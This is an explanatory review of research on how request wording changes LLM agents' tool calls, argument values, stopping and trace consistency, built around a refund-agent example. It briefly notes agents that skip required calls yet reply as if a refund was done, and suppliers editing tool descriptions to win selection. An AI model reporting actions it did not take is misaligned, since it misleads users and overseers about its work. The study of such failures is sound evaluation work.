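| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |

The second description brought every model's average call frequency to at least 94%, but the third did not, so rewriting a tool description does not always work. Rejecting answers given without a tool call worked fully only for Qwen3-8B, because the other two models often answered again without calling the tool. The number of wider comparisons still fell to one, so that count alone would make the fix look more reliable than it was.

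In the original loop, models requested a tool by writing a line of plain text. Most recent models also have a native interface, a special format for tool calls. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried it with Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, all three called a tool in every molecule run under every wording. On other tasks, the native interface sometimes made call frequency vary more with the wording. On tables, Mistral's call frequency ranged from 28% to 90%, a wider range than with plain text. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's ranged from 24% to 84%, compared with a spread of 9 points with plain text.

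A further test left the calls alone and replaced some of the tool's answers with wrong ones. When half the answers were wrong, call frequency varied as much as before, but none of the 12 comparisons was still wider. The equation predicts this, since a missed call does less harm when the tool is often wrong.

Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model, called a tool in at most 3% of runs when the closing clause was "respond with only the option letter", compared with at least 61% under each of the other wordings. Being asked for only a letter, which a tool call is not, doesn't by itself explain the difference, because three of the other wordings also asked for only a letter and the model usually called a tool under those. When every wording had the same closing sentence, it called a tool in every run.

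The six models barely agreed on which wordings produced the most calls, so there was no single wording for developers to avoid. Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen3 models with at least 14 billion parameters called almost every time on molecules and graphs, but Qwen2.5-72B varied more than any other model tested.

### One verb and the decision inside the model

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked inside models to see how a request affects the decision to call a tool. They gave Qwen3-8B a tool for writing files and a programming task, then changed only the verb at the start of the request. The model began a tool call when given a verb such as "write" or "save", and an ordinary reply when given one such as "discuss" or "explore". A special marker opens each tool call, so the researchers could identify the decision from the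 first token of the response.

These requests differ in meaning, so they are not paraphrases. An agent asked to discuss a function is right to answer in prose, because the user has not asked for a file. The experiment is useful for understanding the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often a single word has this effect, because Gong and colleagues kept only pairs of requests in which changing the verb changed the agent's decision.

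As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token. Gong and colleagues took the numbers at the end of the prompt as they entered layer 24 and subtracted the "discuss" version from the "write" version. Averaging this difference over 300 pairs gave what they call the tool-call vector:

μ = average of [h(write) − h(discuss)],

where h is the list of numbers and the two verbs stand for the two groups. On 200 new pairs, adding μ during a "discuss" request made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it during a "write" request stopped every call. The words of the request stayed the same, so this is evidence that the vector influences the decision and doesn't merely accompany it.

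The evidence suggests that verbs like "discuss" suppress calls more than verbs like "write" prompt them. With neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process", the average probability of a call was already 0.85, compared with 0.004 for the "discuss" group. The tendency to call came largely from the part of the scaffold that shows the model how to format a call. Without that part, the probability was almost zero for both groups, and with that part alone it was above 0.99 for both. Verbs like "discuss" activated internal features that counteracted this tendency. Disabling the five most influential features raised the call rate for those requests to 25.5%, so they explain only part of the effect.

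The vector also worked outside the original task, though less reliably. In longer customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, subtracting it stopped 37% of Qwen3-8B's tool calls, and adding it started a call in 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%. Six other open models, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, had similar vectors.

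Both this study and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's suggest that the text describing the tools strongly affects how readily a model calls them. This is useful for developers because they can edit that text, while they can't control which verbs their customers use.

### Polite requests and missing actions

Customers often ask for things without using a direct verb. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested how more recent models respond to such requests when working with email and other office tools. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote each request in several styles, and GPT-5.4 checked whether each version was still a request for the same thing. Indirect versions hinted at what the user needed, and formal versions used complete sentences without slang or contractions.

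The researchers used 50 conversations from ToolTalk, which checks whether the agent makes the required calls, and 90 email tasks from WorkBench, which checks the final state of the system. They ran each version three times. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-5.6-terra's results changed from those with the original wording.

| Style | ToolTalk success | Required calls made in ToolTalk | WorkBench success | WorkBench tasks with no tool call |
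|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −22.4 | −11.3 | −10.7 | +1.1 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −10.3 | −12.2 | +11.9 |
| Casual | −4.0 | −2.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Verbose | −4.7 | −2.5 | −1.9 | −0.4 |

The drops in success were statistically significant for indirect and formal requests but not for casual or verbose ones. In ToolTalk, the agent skipped required calls but did not make detectably more wrong ones. For indirect requests, the rate of wrong calls rose by 3 points. This could easily be chance, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out a real increase.

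The pattern is clearest for formal requests in WorkBench. The share of tasks with no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, a rise almost equal to the fall in success, while unwanted changes to the system fell from 8.9% to 4.8% of tasks. A company that monitored only harmful actions would conclude that the agent was safer for formal customers, even though it took no action on about one in eight of their requests. An agent that asked for confirmation before acting would also fail this test, although in a real conversation the user could answer "yes".

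The evidence on indirect requests in WorkBench is weaker. The agent almost always called at least one tool, so its failures were not simply a failure to start. Also, 26 of the 90 indirect rewrites failed the researchers' checks, often because they had lost the name of the record to change. The published comparison still includes all 90, so some of the 10.7-point loss may come from requests that lacked necessary information.

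An agent's actions can change considerably while its success rate barely changes. In WorkBench, Chen and colleagues also scored how closely the agent's calls matched the expected ones, penalising both missing and extra calls. With casual wording, this score fell by almost 15 points, the largest fall for any style, while the success rate fell by only 0.4 points. The agent evidently reached the right result through different calls, as the refund agent does under phrasing B. Chen and colleagues don't report which calls changed.

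Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem is how visible the main verb is. A formal customer might write "I would be grateful if you could refund order 4417", where "refund" is no longer the main verb. In the WorkBench tasks, the original verb remained the main verb in only 5% of indirect rewrites and 16% of formal ones, compared with 26–31% of plain rewrites. But it also did so in just 14% of verbose rewrites, which did almost no harm, so the verb's position can't be the whole explanation.

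Indirect wording also lowered success in ToolTalk by 19.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 14.3 for Kimi-K2.6. Formal wording significantly lowered success for both GPT models but not for Kimi. GPT-5.6-terra had the highest success with the original wording, but its success fell significantly under more of the styles and dialects than either of the other models' did, so choosing the model that scored best on the original wording would not have avoided the problem.

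### Choosing between tools

Once a model has decided to call a tool, the wording of the request can still lead it to choose the wrong one. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, traced failed calls back to the first step that went wrong. In one of their tasks, a traveller asks how to get from a hotel to an exhibition centre by metro and adds "give me the way to go, not just the time". The agent must choose between a tool that calculates a route and one that estimates travel time. If the traveller worded that addition more loosely, the agent could easily choose the travel-time tool by mistake.

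Zheng and colleagues gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, short tasks that each needed one tool, then disturbed different parts of the process.

| What changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Whether the tool ran properly | 68.8% |
| The tool's output | 45.5% |

In ToolRobustBench, when a changed request caused a failure, the first error was choosing the wrong tool in 89.9% of cases. The agents tested by Chen and colleagues mostly left calls out instead. The design of the tests may explain the difference. In ToolRobustBench, the model had to produce a single tool call, so it had little opportunity to reply in prose. The email tasks used by Chen and colleagues often needed several actions, and the agent could take only some of them and still sound helpful.

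The 77.3% figure covers four kinds of change to the request, only one of which was rewording; the others removed details, added distractions or introduced contradictions. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. In their mildest forms, the four kinds together left each model's success between 90% and 99%. The ranking of the steps depends on how severely Zheng and colleagues disturbed each one, so it doesn't show which step is weakest in ordinary use.

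A small follow-up with GPT-5.4-mini shows why it matters where an error begins. On 30 tasks with changed requests, the researchers told the model to reason carefully about the arguments. The number solved stayed at 21, as one would expect if most of the failures began with the wrong tool. On 30 tasks with altered tool names, they added familiar names beside the new ones, and the number solved rose from 21 to 30.

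The developer's wording also affects which tool a model chooses. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues) found that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models choose it over its competitors. A supplier could exploit this to win more traffic without improving its tool.

In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) changed how models express their choice of tool. Models normally write a tool call in a strict format that software can read. Under the new method, they write a short passage of reasoning and then "yes" or "no" next to the name of every tool. Across ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the share of correct selections from 69.1% to 87.5%. The plain language may not account for the whole gain, because the method also makes models consider each tool in turn and choose tools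 separately from writing the reply. Either change could help by itself.

Johnson and colleagues also had a model reword the system prompts and tool descriptions, but not the users' messages. Average accuracy rose slightly with the standard format, from 68.4% to 69.9%, and fell with the yes-or-no list, from 89.6% to 85.3%. The list was still much more accurate, though slightly more sensitive to the rewording. Johnson and colleagues work for a company that developed the method, and they tested it on only 32 user messages and on tools that took no arguments, which makes the task easier than issuing a refund.

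### Filling in the arguments

An agent can choose the right tool and give it the wrong value. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, reworded 200 requests from a standard test of tool calls and gave them to nine models, most of them from 2024. The share of correct calls fell for every model, by 7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by up to 17.5 for the others. (The scores printed for Claude 3.5 Haiku are identical to GPT-4o-mini's and don't match the percentage falls beside them, so one set is probably a mistake.)

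Between 70% and 90% of the errors came from argument values. When a request about humidity in "Miami,Florida" was reworded to say "Miami,FL", models passed "Miami, FL" to the weather tool, but the test accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that most of these failures come from the scoring rather than the models, although they don't report how many of the rejected values would have worked.

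Whether such a difference matters in deployment depends on the tool. A weather service that recognises "Miami, FL" will return the same forecast. A shop database that stores order numbers as plain digits may find nothing if the agent searches for "#4417", and the agent will then tell the customer that the order doesn't exist. The engineer can usually fix this in find_order by removing everything except the digits, which is easier than training the model to ignore how customers write numbers.

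### Reading the result

If the tool returns a direct answer, the wording of the request seems to have little effect on how the model uses that answer. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the tool's answer in the prompt, no model's accuracy on molecules, graphs or music varied by more than 6 points across the wordings. This was true even in music, where the tools were often wrong or incomplete and accuracy was only about 60%.

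Finding an answer in a longer text is harder. Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler system that searched a person's inbox, gave a model the five best matches and asked it to answer a question. With their best search method, indirect wording lowered GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 92.8% to 89.5%. The search found the right email slightly less often, but this explained only about half of the drop. In one example, the right email was the top result, but the model still answered the indirectly worded question incorrectly.

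The researchers examined 44 cases in which the model had the right email and answered the original question correctly but failed after rewording. The most common error, in 19 cases, was an answer the email didn't support. Four answers were of the wrong type, such as a name instead of a time, and two said the information was missing when it was there. These last two kinds of error never occurred with the original wording, which suggests that the model had misread the question rather than the email. In another nine cases, the reference answer or the scoring was at fault.

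Wording can also change what the model reads. With a search method that matches individual words, verbose requests lowered GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy by 26 points, because the extra words brought up irrelevant emails. With a better search method, the loss was 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6 lost about as much as GPT-5.6-terra with the word-matching search. The engineer should therefore replace the search component, since a different model would have received the same irrelevant emails.

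### Knowing when to stop

An agent can stop too soon or carry on for too long. The missing actions in ToolTalk are partly due to agents stopping too soon, replying after they have made only some of the required calls. The user may not notice, since a fluent reply can describe a refund as approved when no money has moved.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the opposite failure when they gave models empty tools, which always answered "no information". On the table questions, four of the six models kept calling these tools until they ran out of calls, in 17–68% of runs. With working tools, the native interface reduced the share of runs in which Llama-3.1-8B ran out of calls from 61% to 8%. But with empty tools, Qwen3-8B still ran out in 44% of runs under that interface.

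These failures also made comparisons between models more sensitive to wording. On tables, the empty tools increased this sensitivity in 32 of 45 comparisons, while working tools increased it in 15. Excluding runs that reached a limit or contained an invalid call removed about half of the increase on tables but none in mathematics. Stopping problems therefore explain part of the effect on tables, but something else must explain it in mathematics. The table results also vary more by chance. When the researchers repeated Phi-4's runs on tables, about half of its answers changed.

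None of these studies directly measured how wording changes when an agent stops, so there is less evidence on this than on the decision to call a tool. Comparing the length of runs and where two traces first diverge would help fill the gap.

### Small models and short runs

Much of the detail about why models miss calls comes from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the best commercial ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also switched off the extended reasoning that many current models use. When they switched it on for Qwen3-8B, the model called a tool in only 12% of molecule runs, down from 84%, because it usually tried to work out the answer itself. Fixes that worked with reasoning off may therefore not work with it on. Chen and colleagues found that newer models still miss actions, but their results don't show whether the same internal mechanism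 is responsible.

Five wordings are also a small sample. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added five more for three of the models, the typical spread on molecules almost tripled with the tool loop but grew by only 12% without tools. Of the 37 molecule comparisons in which the spread had widened, only 6 remained clearly wider once they allowed for chance in the choice of wordings as well as questions. It is well established that the tool loop is sensitive to the wordings they tried, but how sensitive it is to other wordings is uncertain.

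The tasks were short as well. ToolRobustBench needed one tool per task, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski allowed at most six calls. ToolTalk's conversations were longer, but the test restored the correct history before each turn so that a mistake in one turn could not affect the next, a protection that a deployed agent lacks. Suppose a change of wording lowers the chance of making each required call from 99% to 97%, and that the calls are independent. The chance of completing a task with three calls then falls from 97% to 91%, while for a task with 30 calls it falls from 74% to 40%. An agent that checks its own work might recover some of that loss, but these tests were too short to show it.

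## Comparing the steps an agent takes

To learn how a change of wording affected the steps in a run, the shop has to compare traces. Reading them side by side is practical for two refunds but would take too long for two thousand, so researchers reduce the difference between traces to a number. Each of the usual measures misses some differences, which can include a missing identity check.

### Four measures

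| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity | 1 − ED(s, s′) ÷ max(T, T′) | Which tools the agent called, and in what order |
| Frequency similarity | 1 − JSD(p, p′) | The share of calls that went to each tool |
| Argument overlap | Arguments in both calls ÷ arguments in either call | The values the agent passed to a tool |
| Coefficient of variation | σ ÷ μ | How much cost, time or the number of calls varies between runs |

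For sequence similarity, s and s′ are the two lists of tool names, with lengths T and T′. ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. Dividing by the longer length keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For frequency similarity, p and p′ give each tool's share of the calls in the two traces. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both with their average, m:

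JSD(p, p′) = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ p′ log₂(p′ ÷ m).

With base-2 logarithms, the measure is 0 when each tool's share of the calls is the same in both traces, and 1 when the traces have no tool in common. It does not depend on the order of the calls, or on the length of the trace if every tool's share stays the same.

Argument overlap treats each argument as a name with a value, such as "order = 4417". If two calls both contain that pair but one also gives a reason for the refund, they share one argument out of two, so the overlap is 0.5.

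The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose five runs of one request cost 4, 4, 4, 4 and 14 cents. The mean is 6 cents and the standard deviation is 4, so the coefficient is 0.67. Rabanser and colleagues average this coefficient over several resources, such as money, time and calls to the model, and report e raised to minus the average as "resource consistency". On cost alone, five identical runs would score 1, and the example would score 0.51. They use only successful runs, because a run that gives up early uses few resources without completing the task.

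The coefficient is undefined when the mean is zero, which can happen when it is calculated for progress on a task rather than cost. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) therefore compares models only on tasks where every model in a size group made some progress. This also prevents a model that always gives the same trivial answer from looking reliable.

### Scoring the two refunds

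Under phrasing A, the refund agent called find_order, verify_identity, check_policy and issue_refund. Under phrasing B, it left out verify_identity. One deletion turns the first list into the second, and the longer list has four calls, so sequence similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

Frequency similarity compares each tool's share of the calls. Under A, each of the four tools gets a quarter of the calls, while under B, three tools get a third each and verify_identity gets none. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.138, so the similarity is about 0.86.

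Argument overlap depends on how the tester pairs the calls. A common method pairs them by position, so verify_identity under A is paired with check_policy under B, and check_policy under A with issue_refund under B. If those pairs share no arguments, only find_order matches and the average overlap is 0.33. Pairing calls to the same tool would give 1, because the agent passed the same values to every tool it used in both runs. A single skipped step can therefore account for the whole drop in the argument score.

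The next table compares trace A with B and with three other traces the agent might have produced.

| Difference from trace A | Sequence similarity | Frequency similarity | Identity checked before payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity check (trace B) | 0.75 | 0.86 | No |
| Reads the policy before checking identity | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Checks identity after paying | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |
| Reads the policy twice | 0.80 | 0.98 | Yes |

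Reading the policy first is harmless, but it lowers sequence similarity more than leaving out the identity check does. It also gets the same two scores as checking identity after the money is sent, so no threshold on these scores could separate the safe traces from the unsafe ones. The problem is worse in longer runs, since leaving out one call from a trace of 40 still gives a sequence similarity of 0.975.

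The shop therefore needs a list of required and forbidden steps alongside any measure of similarity. The shop might require a successful verify_identity for the right customer before every issue_refund, and forbid a second refund on the same order. A run that breaks either rule fails, however closely it resembles the others. The similarity measure shows how much the remaining behaviour varies, which helps the shop find changes its list doesn't cover.

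### Distances between phrasings and within one

As with success rates, the shop has to repeat each phrasing to separate the effect of wording from chance. It can then calculate W_A, the average similarity between pairs of runs of A, the equivalent figure W_B for B, and X, the average similarity between a run of A and a run of B. These combine into

D = W_A + W_B − 2X.

If the wording has no effect, D will be zero on average, even if the agent is erratic. If runs with the same phrasing resemble each other more than they resemble runs with the other phrasing, D will be positive.

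Suppose the refund agent produces only the two traces above, and skips the identity check in a share a of runs under phrasing A and a share b under phrasing B. With sequence similarity, the average value of D works out as

D = ½(a − b)².

An agent that never skips the check under A and always skips it under B has a D of 0.5. An agent that skips it half the time under both has a D of zero, even though two of its runs will differ half the time. If an agent skips the check in 10% of runs under A and 60% under B, D is 0.125.

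D is not very sensitive to small effects because the formula squares the difference. Skip rates of 10% and 20%, for example, give a D of only 0.005. A tester who already suspects that phrasing affects the identity check should directly compare how often the agent skips it under each phrasing, and use D to look for changes that nobody predicted.

To judge whether D could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the labels A and B among the runs of a task and recalculate D, perhaps a thousand times. If the true labels give a larger D than 95% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

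Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) give this comparison a formal basis in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They calculate D for each task, using traces from the original request and from altered versions, and test whether the average over many tasks is above zero. D estimates the squared "maximum mean discrepancy" between two groups. It behaves like a squared distance only if the similarity measure meets a mathematical condition called positive definiteness, which similarity scores built on edit distance may not meet. Raj and colleagues propose a substitute that considers every way of lining up two traces and gives less weight to those that need more edits, instead of using only the one that needs the fewest.

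Costs need the same treatment. If every run of A costs 4 cents and every run of B costs 12, the coefficient of variation is zero for each phrasing. The shop has to compare the two averages to see that B is three times as expensive.

### What agents repeat when the request stays the same

Studies that repeat one identical request provide figures like W_A, which the shop needs as a baseline, but they contain no information about wording.

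In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, producing 1,140 traces. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all at a temperature of 1. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so differences between runs had to start with the model.

Sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents learn a stable procedure and vary the details, such as search terms and the text of emails. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from the method, since Yagubyan paired calls by position, so one extra call can misalign every later pair. Yagubyan acknowledges this.

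When two runs differed, the first difference occurred in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that a company could monitor an agent by comparing only its first two calls with a reference trace. But the runs averaged only about two calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones, so there were few later steps where a first difference could occur. The pattern could be different for an agent that makes 40 calls.

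Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Sequence similarity was 0.79 on these tasks, compared with 0.89 on the rest, and argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72. Yagubyan advises companies to make requests clearer before switching models. The advice is sensible, but the vague tasks were not rewordings of the clear ones, so the result concerns missing information more than phrasing.

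*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) used a larger sample and newer models. Four models each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered every question ten times, with the same prompt each time and a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agent could search for documents, open one, or finish with an answer. In ten runs of a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2.

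Counting distinct sequences is simple but crude, because nine identical runs and one with an extra search count as two sequences, as do ten runs split evenly between two unrelated strategies. When runs first diverged also varied much more between models than a single average suggests. By the second step, Llama's runs had diverged on 50.5% of questions, compared with only 4–6% for Claude's and GPT-5's.

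On 50 coding tasks, Mehta measured how much the number of steps varied across five runs. The coefficient of variation was 18% for Claude, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini and 69% for Llama. The models ranked in the same order as on the questions. The averages ranged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 for Gemini, so a company choosing between them would have to budget for both the length of a typical run and its variability.

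### "What but not when"

Rabanser and colleagues compared repeated runs of identical tasks with 15 models, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They found that the runs were substantially more similar in how often agents took each action than in the order of those actions. They call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a limitation in planning.

Part of this gap is built into the formulas. Let n be the number of calls that two traces have in common, ignoring order. Then

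JSD ≤ 1 − n ÷ max(T, T′) ≤ ED ÷ max(T, T′),

so frequency similarity can never be lower than sequence similarity for the same pair. The refund traces show why this matters. Their shared calls are in exactly the same order and the only difference is a missing call, yet they score 0.86 on frequency and 0.75 on sequence. Someone who looked only at the gap might blame the order.

The middle term of the inequality, the longer trace's length minus n, is the smallest edit distance that any reordering could achieve, so only edits beyond that number are due to order. For the two refunds, the minimum and the actual distance are both 1, so none of the distance is due to order. For the agent that reads the policy first, the minimum is 0 and the actual distance is 2, so all of it is due to order. Agents may well vary their order as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, but subtracting the minimum would show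 the size of the effect more clearly.

Resource consistency was noticeably lower on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended questions, than on τ-bench's airline tasks, and for most models it was lower still on harder GAIA questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. A company that moves to a more capable model could therefore find that its traces vary more even as its success rate rises.

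### Does variation predict failure?

If erratic traces were a sign of failure, a company could use them to detect likely failures without knowing the right answers. Yagubyan's results seem to support this link. Each combination of a model and a task has one similarity score, and Yagubyan split the combinations at the median score. The agents were correct in 90.2% of runs in the high-similarity half and 61.2% in the low-similarity half. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness.

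The scoring explains some of this difference. Yagubyan marked a run as correct only if the agent called every tool on a list for that task. An agent that leaves out one of those tools in some runs therefore lowers both its similarity and its correctness. The scoring also checked only a few key arguments, so it is less surprising that variation in the other arguments did no harm. Similarity describes a whole set of runs, so the result doesn't show that the unusual run in a set is the one that fails.

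Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. A hard task may require more searching, which gives runs more chances to diverge, and the agent may fail it for reasons unrelated to that divergence. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) pooled the runs of 19 coding agents across tasks and found that longer traces were associated with failure. The relationship reversed when it compared successful and failed runs on the same task. Harder tasks had longer traces, so the pooled result reflected differences in difficulty.

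Mehta checked for this effect directly. Mehta classed questions with at most two sequences as consistent and those with four or more as inconsistent, then sorted the questions by how often all four models answered them correctly. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones.

| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
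|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

The gaps are mostly much smaller among questions of similar difficulty, though some of these groups contain fewer than ten questions. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty as a continuous variable, the relationship remained significant for Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama but disappeared for Claude. This adjustment may overcorrect slightly, because the difficulty measure includes the tested model's own results. Even so, difficulty seems to account for most of the raw gap.

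The hard questions also show that an agent can be consistently wrong. In 61 cases, a model took at most two different sequences of steps on a hard question, and its majority answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 were marking errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". More lenient marking made all four gaps positive, at 9 to 16 points. In the rest of the 52 cases, the model took nearly the same path every time and reached a wrong answer. Across all 200 questions, 5.5% to 10% were consistently wrong, depending on the model. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, so consistent traces are least informative about correctness for Claude, the most consistent model.

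Mehta also tested whether agreement between runs could be used to improve accuracy. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs gave the same answer raised it to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but they then answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini gained only about a point. A refund agent couldn't be run three times on live accounts, since it might make three payments. The shop would have to run copies in a test database and then carry out the result once.

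Early differences were poor predictors of wrong answers. Mehta measured how well agreement at the second step ranked correct answers above wrong ones, and the scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This counts against Yagubyan's suggestion of using the first two calls to predict failure, at least for agents that search for information.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several trace measures as predictors of success. The study tested five models, including MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5-9B, on customer-service and other tool-use tasks. For each task, the researchers ran the agent once at temperature 0 and three more times at 0.7, without changing the request, and used agreement between the runs to predict whether the first had succeeded. The measures of agreement that usually did best were the overlap between the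 sets of tools used, ignoring order and repetition, and another model's judgement of whether the runs had reached the same outcome. No method worked well for every model and task, and the uncertainty was often too large to rank the methods firmly.

A paraphrase set could provide a better test, because if the paraphrases are faithful, the task and its difficulty stay the same across phrasings. The shop could then check whether the agent fails more often on the phrasings that produce more erratic traces. Yagubyan and Mehta couldn't do this because each used only one wording per task.

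### Traces under changed requests

Raj and colleagues changed the wording of requests and compared the steps two agents took. The agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-mini and OpenHands with Kimi K2, were tested on 500 coding tasks, 64 data-processing tasks and 500 function-calling tasks. Each version of a request was run three times.

| Study | Models or agents | What changed between the compared runs |
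|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | Six models | Nothing |
| Mehta | Four models | Nothing |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 models | Nothing, since they scored reworded tasks only for success |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Five models | Temperature |
| Raj and colleagues | Two agents | Wording, added noise or the task's environment |

Raj and colleagues reworded some requests with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into another language and back. They added typos or irrelevant text to others, such as "How are you doing today?" before a bug report. In separate tests, they changed the environment, for example by moving the bug report to an issue tracker that the agent had to query.

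After changes to the request, the agents' pass-or-fail results agreed fairly well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.90. Changes to the environment had a larger effect. With the issue tracker, OpenHands solved only about 25% of the coding tasks. Its frequency similarity was still 0.93, but its sequence similarity was 0.55. When function calls had to be in XML instead of JSON, its accuracy fell to almost zero because it kept producing malformed XML.

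These results suggest that wording matters less than some changes to the environment, but they don't establish how much wording changes an agent's steps. Raj and colleagues plot trace scores for the reworded requests, but the failures they analyse in detail come mostly from the environment. Their test of pass-or-fail results requires perfect agreement, so chance differences between runs alone can make an agent fail. Only their trace test, which uses D, separates these chance differences from the effects of the changes being tested.

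Some altered requests also changed the task. One original request asked for the colour values of "navy, purple and maroon", and the altered version asked for "navy blue, purple, and burgundy". The agent failed the altered version, perhaps because it looked up burgundy instead of maroon.

The scores are hard to interpret for agents with few tools. In the data-processing tasks, almost every action Codex took was a call to the same tool, which runs commands. If two traces contain only calls to that tool, their frequency similarity is 1 whatever the commands do, and their sequence similarity is the shorter length divided by the longer. Codex's score of about 0.65 on these tasks therefore mostly reflects differences in run length. A tester would have to compare the commands themselves to learn whether one run deleted a file that another only read.

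Raj and colleagues' measure also failed to detect differences in function arguments because it recorded only the function's name. In one pair of traces, the agent called the same function with the same main values but set an optional scale to "medium" in only one. The measure counted the two traces as identical. For a refund agent, such a measure could fail to distinguish a partial refund from a full one.

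They also tried giving more weight to differences near the end of a trace, reasoning that early variation is often harmless exploration. This raised the similarity scores on the coding tasks, which suggests that most differences came early. The weighting would be a mistake for a refund agent, because the identity check comes early and matters more than the closing message.

### When varied routes are harmless or useful

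A company that rewarded uniform traces could penalise good behaviour. Two competent employees might handle the steps of a refund in different orders, and customers would have no reason to care. Mehta's temperature tests offer some support for this view, though the sample is small. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made two models vary their steps more but did not change their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one sequence on each of 20 questions to an average of 1.7, with accuracy at 85% both times. Gemini 3 Pro went from 1.0 to 2.2, with accuracy at 75% both times.

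Varying its steps can also help an agent recover from a bad start. Of the 69 cases in which a model took at least four different sequences of steps on a hard question, 27 included at least one correct answer. An agent that repeated the same wrong steps every time would never have found it. The variety is useful only if someone can recognise which of the ten answers is right.

Some researchers deliberately train agents to vary the steps they take. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that starts several continuations from the same point in a task and trains the model to keep more than one successful one. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026), training for varied behaviour raised success from 77.9% to 85.4% when the researchers disrupted the environment. Success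 within a user's constraints rose from 77.1% to 85.4%. If the shop's usual search tool is down, an agent that knows another way to find an order can still help the customer.

These benefits come from having several good routes available, even if a customer's phrasing doesn't affect which one the agent takes. If one route costs three times as much as another, the shop would want the agent to use it when the cheaper one fails, not whenever a message ends with "please refund it".

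One way to allow for variety is to compare each trace with a map of acceptable routes instead of with another trace. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. It maps the screens of ten apps and the actions that lead from one screen to another, then marks the valid routes for each of 169 tasks. An agent could take any of these routes without penalty. Even so, 51% of the successful runs by 11 models included a wrong turn or a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest score for recovering after leaving a valid route.

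These detours were not simply different styles of working, although a valid route missing from the map would also have counted as a detour. Zhang and colleagues gave each task both a short instruction and a detailed, step-by-step one. The detailed instruction gives the agent more information as well as different wording, so their results don't isolate the effect of phrasing either. A refund agent has far fewer steps than a phone app has screens, so the shop could probably draw its map by hand.

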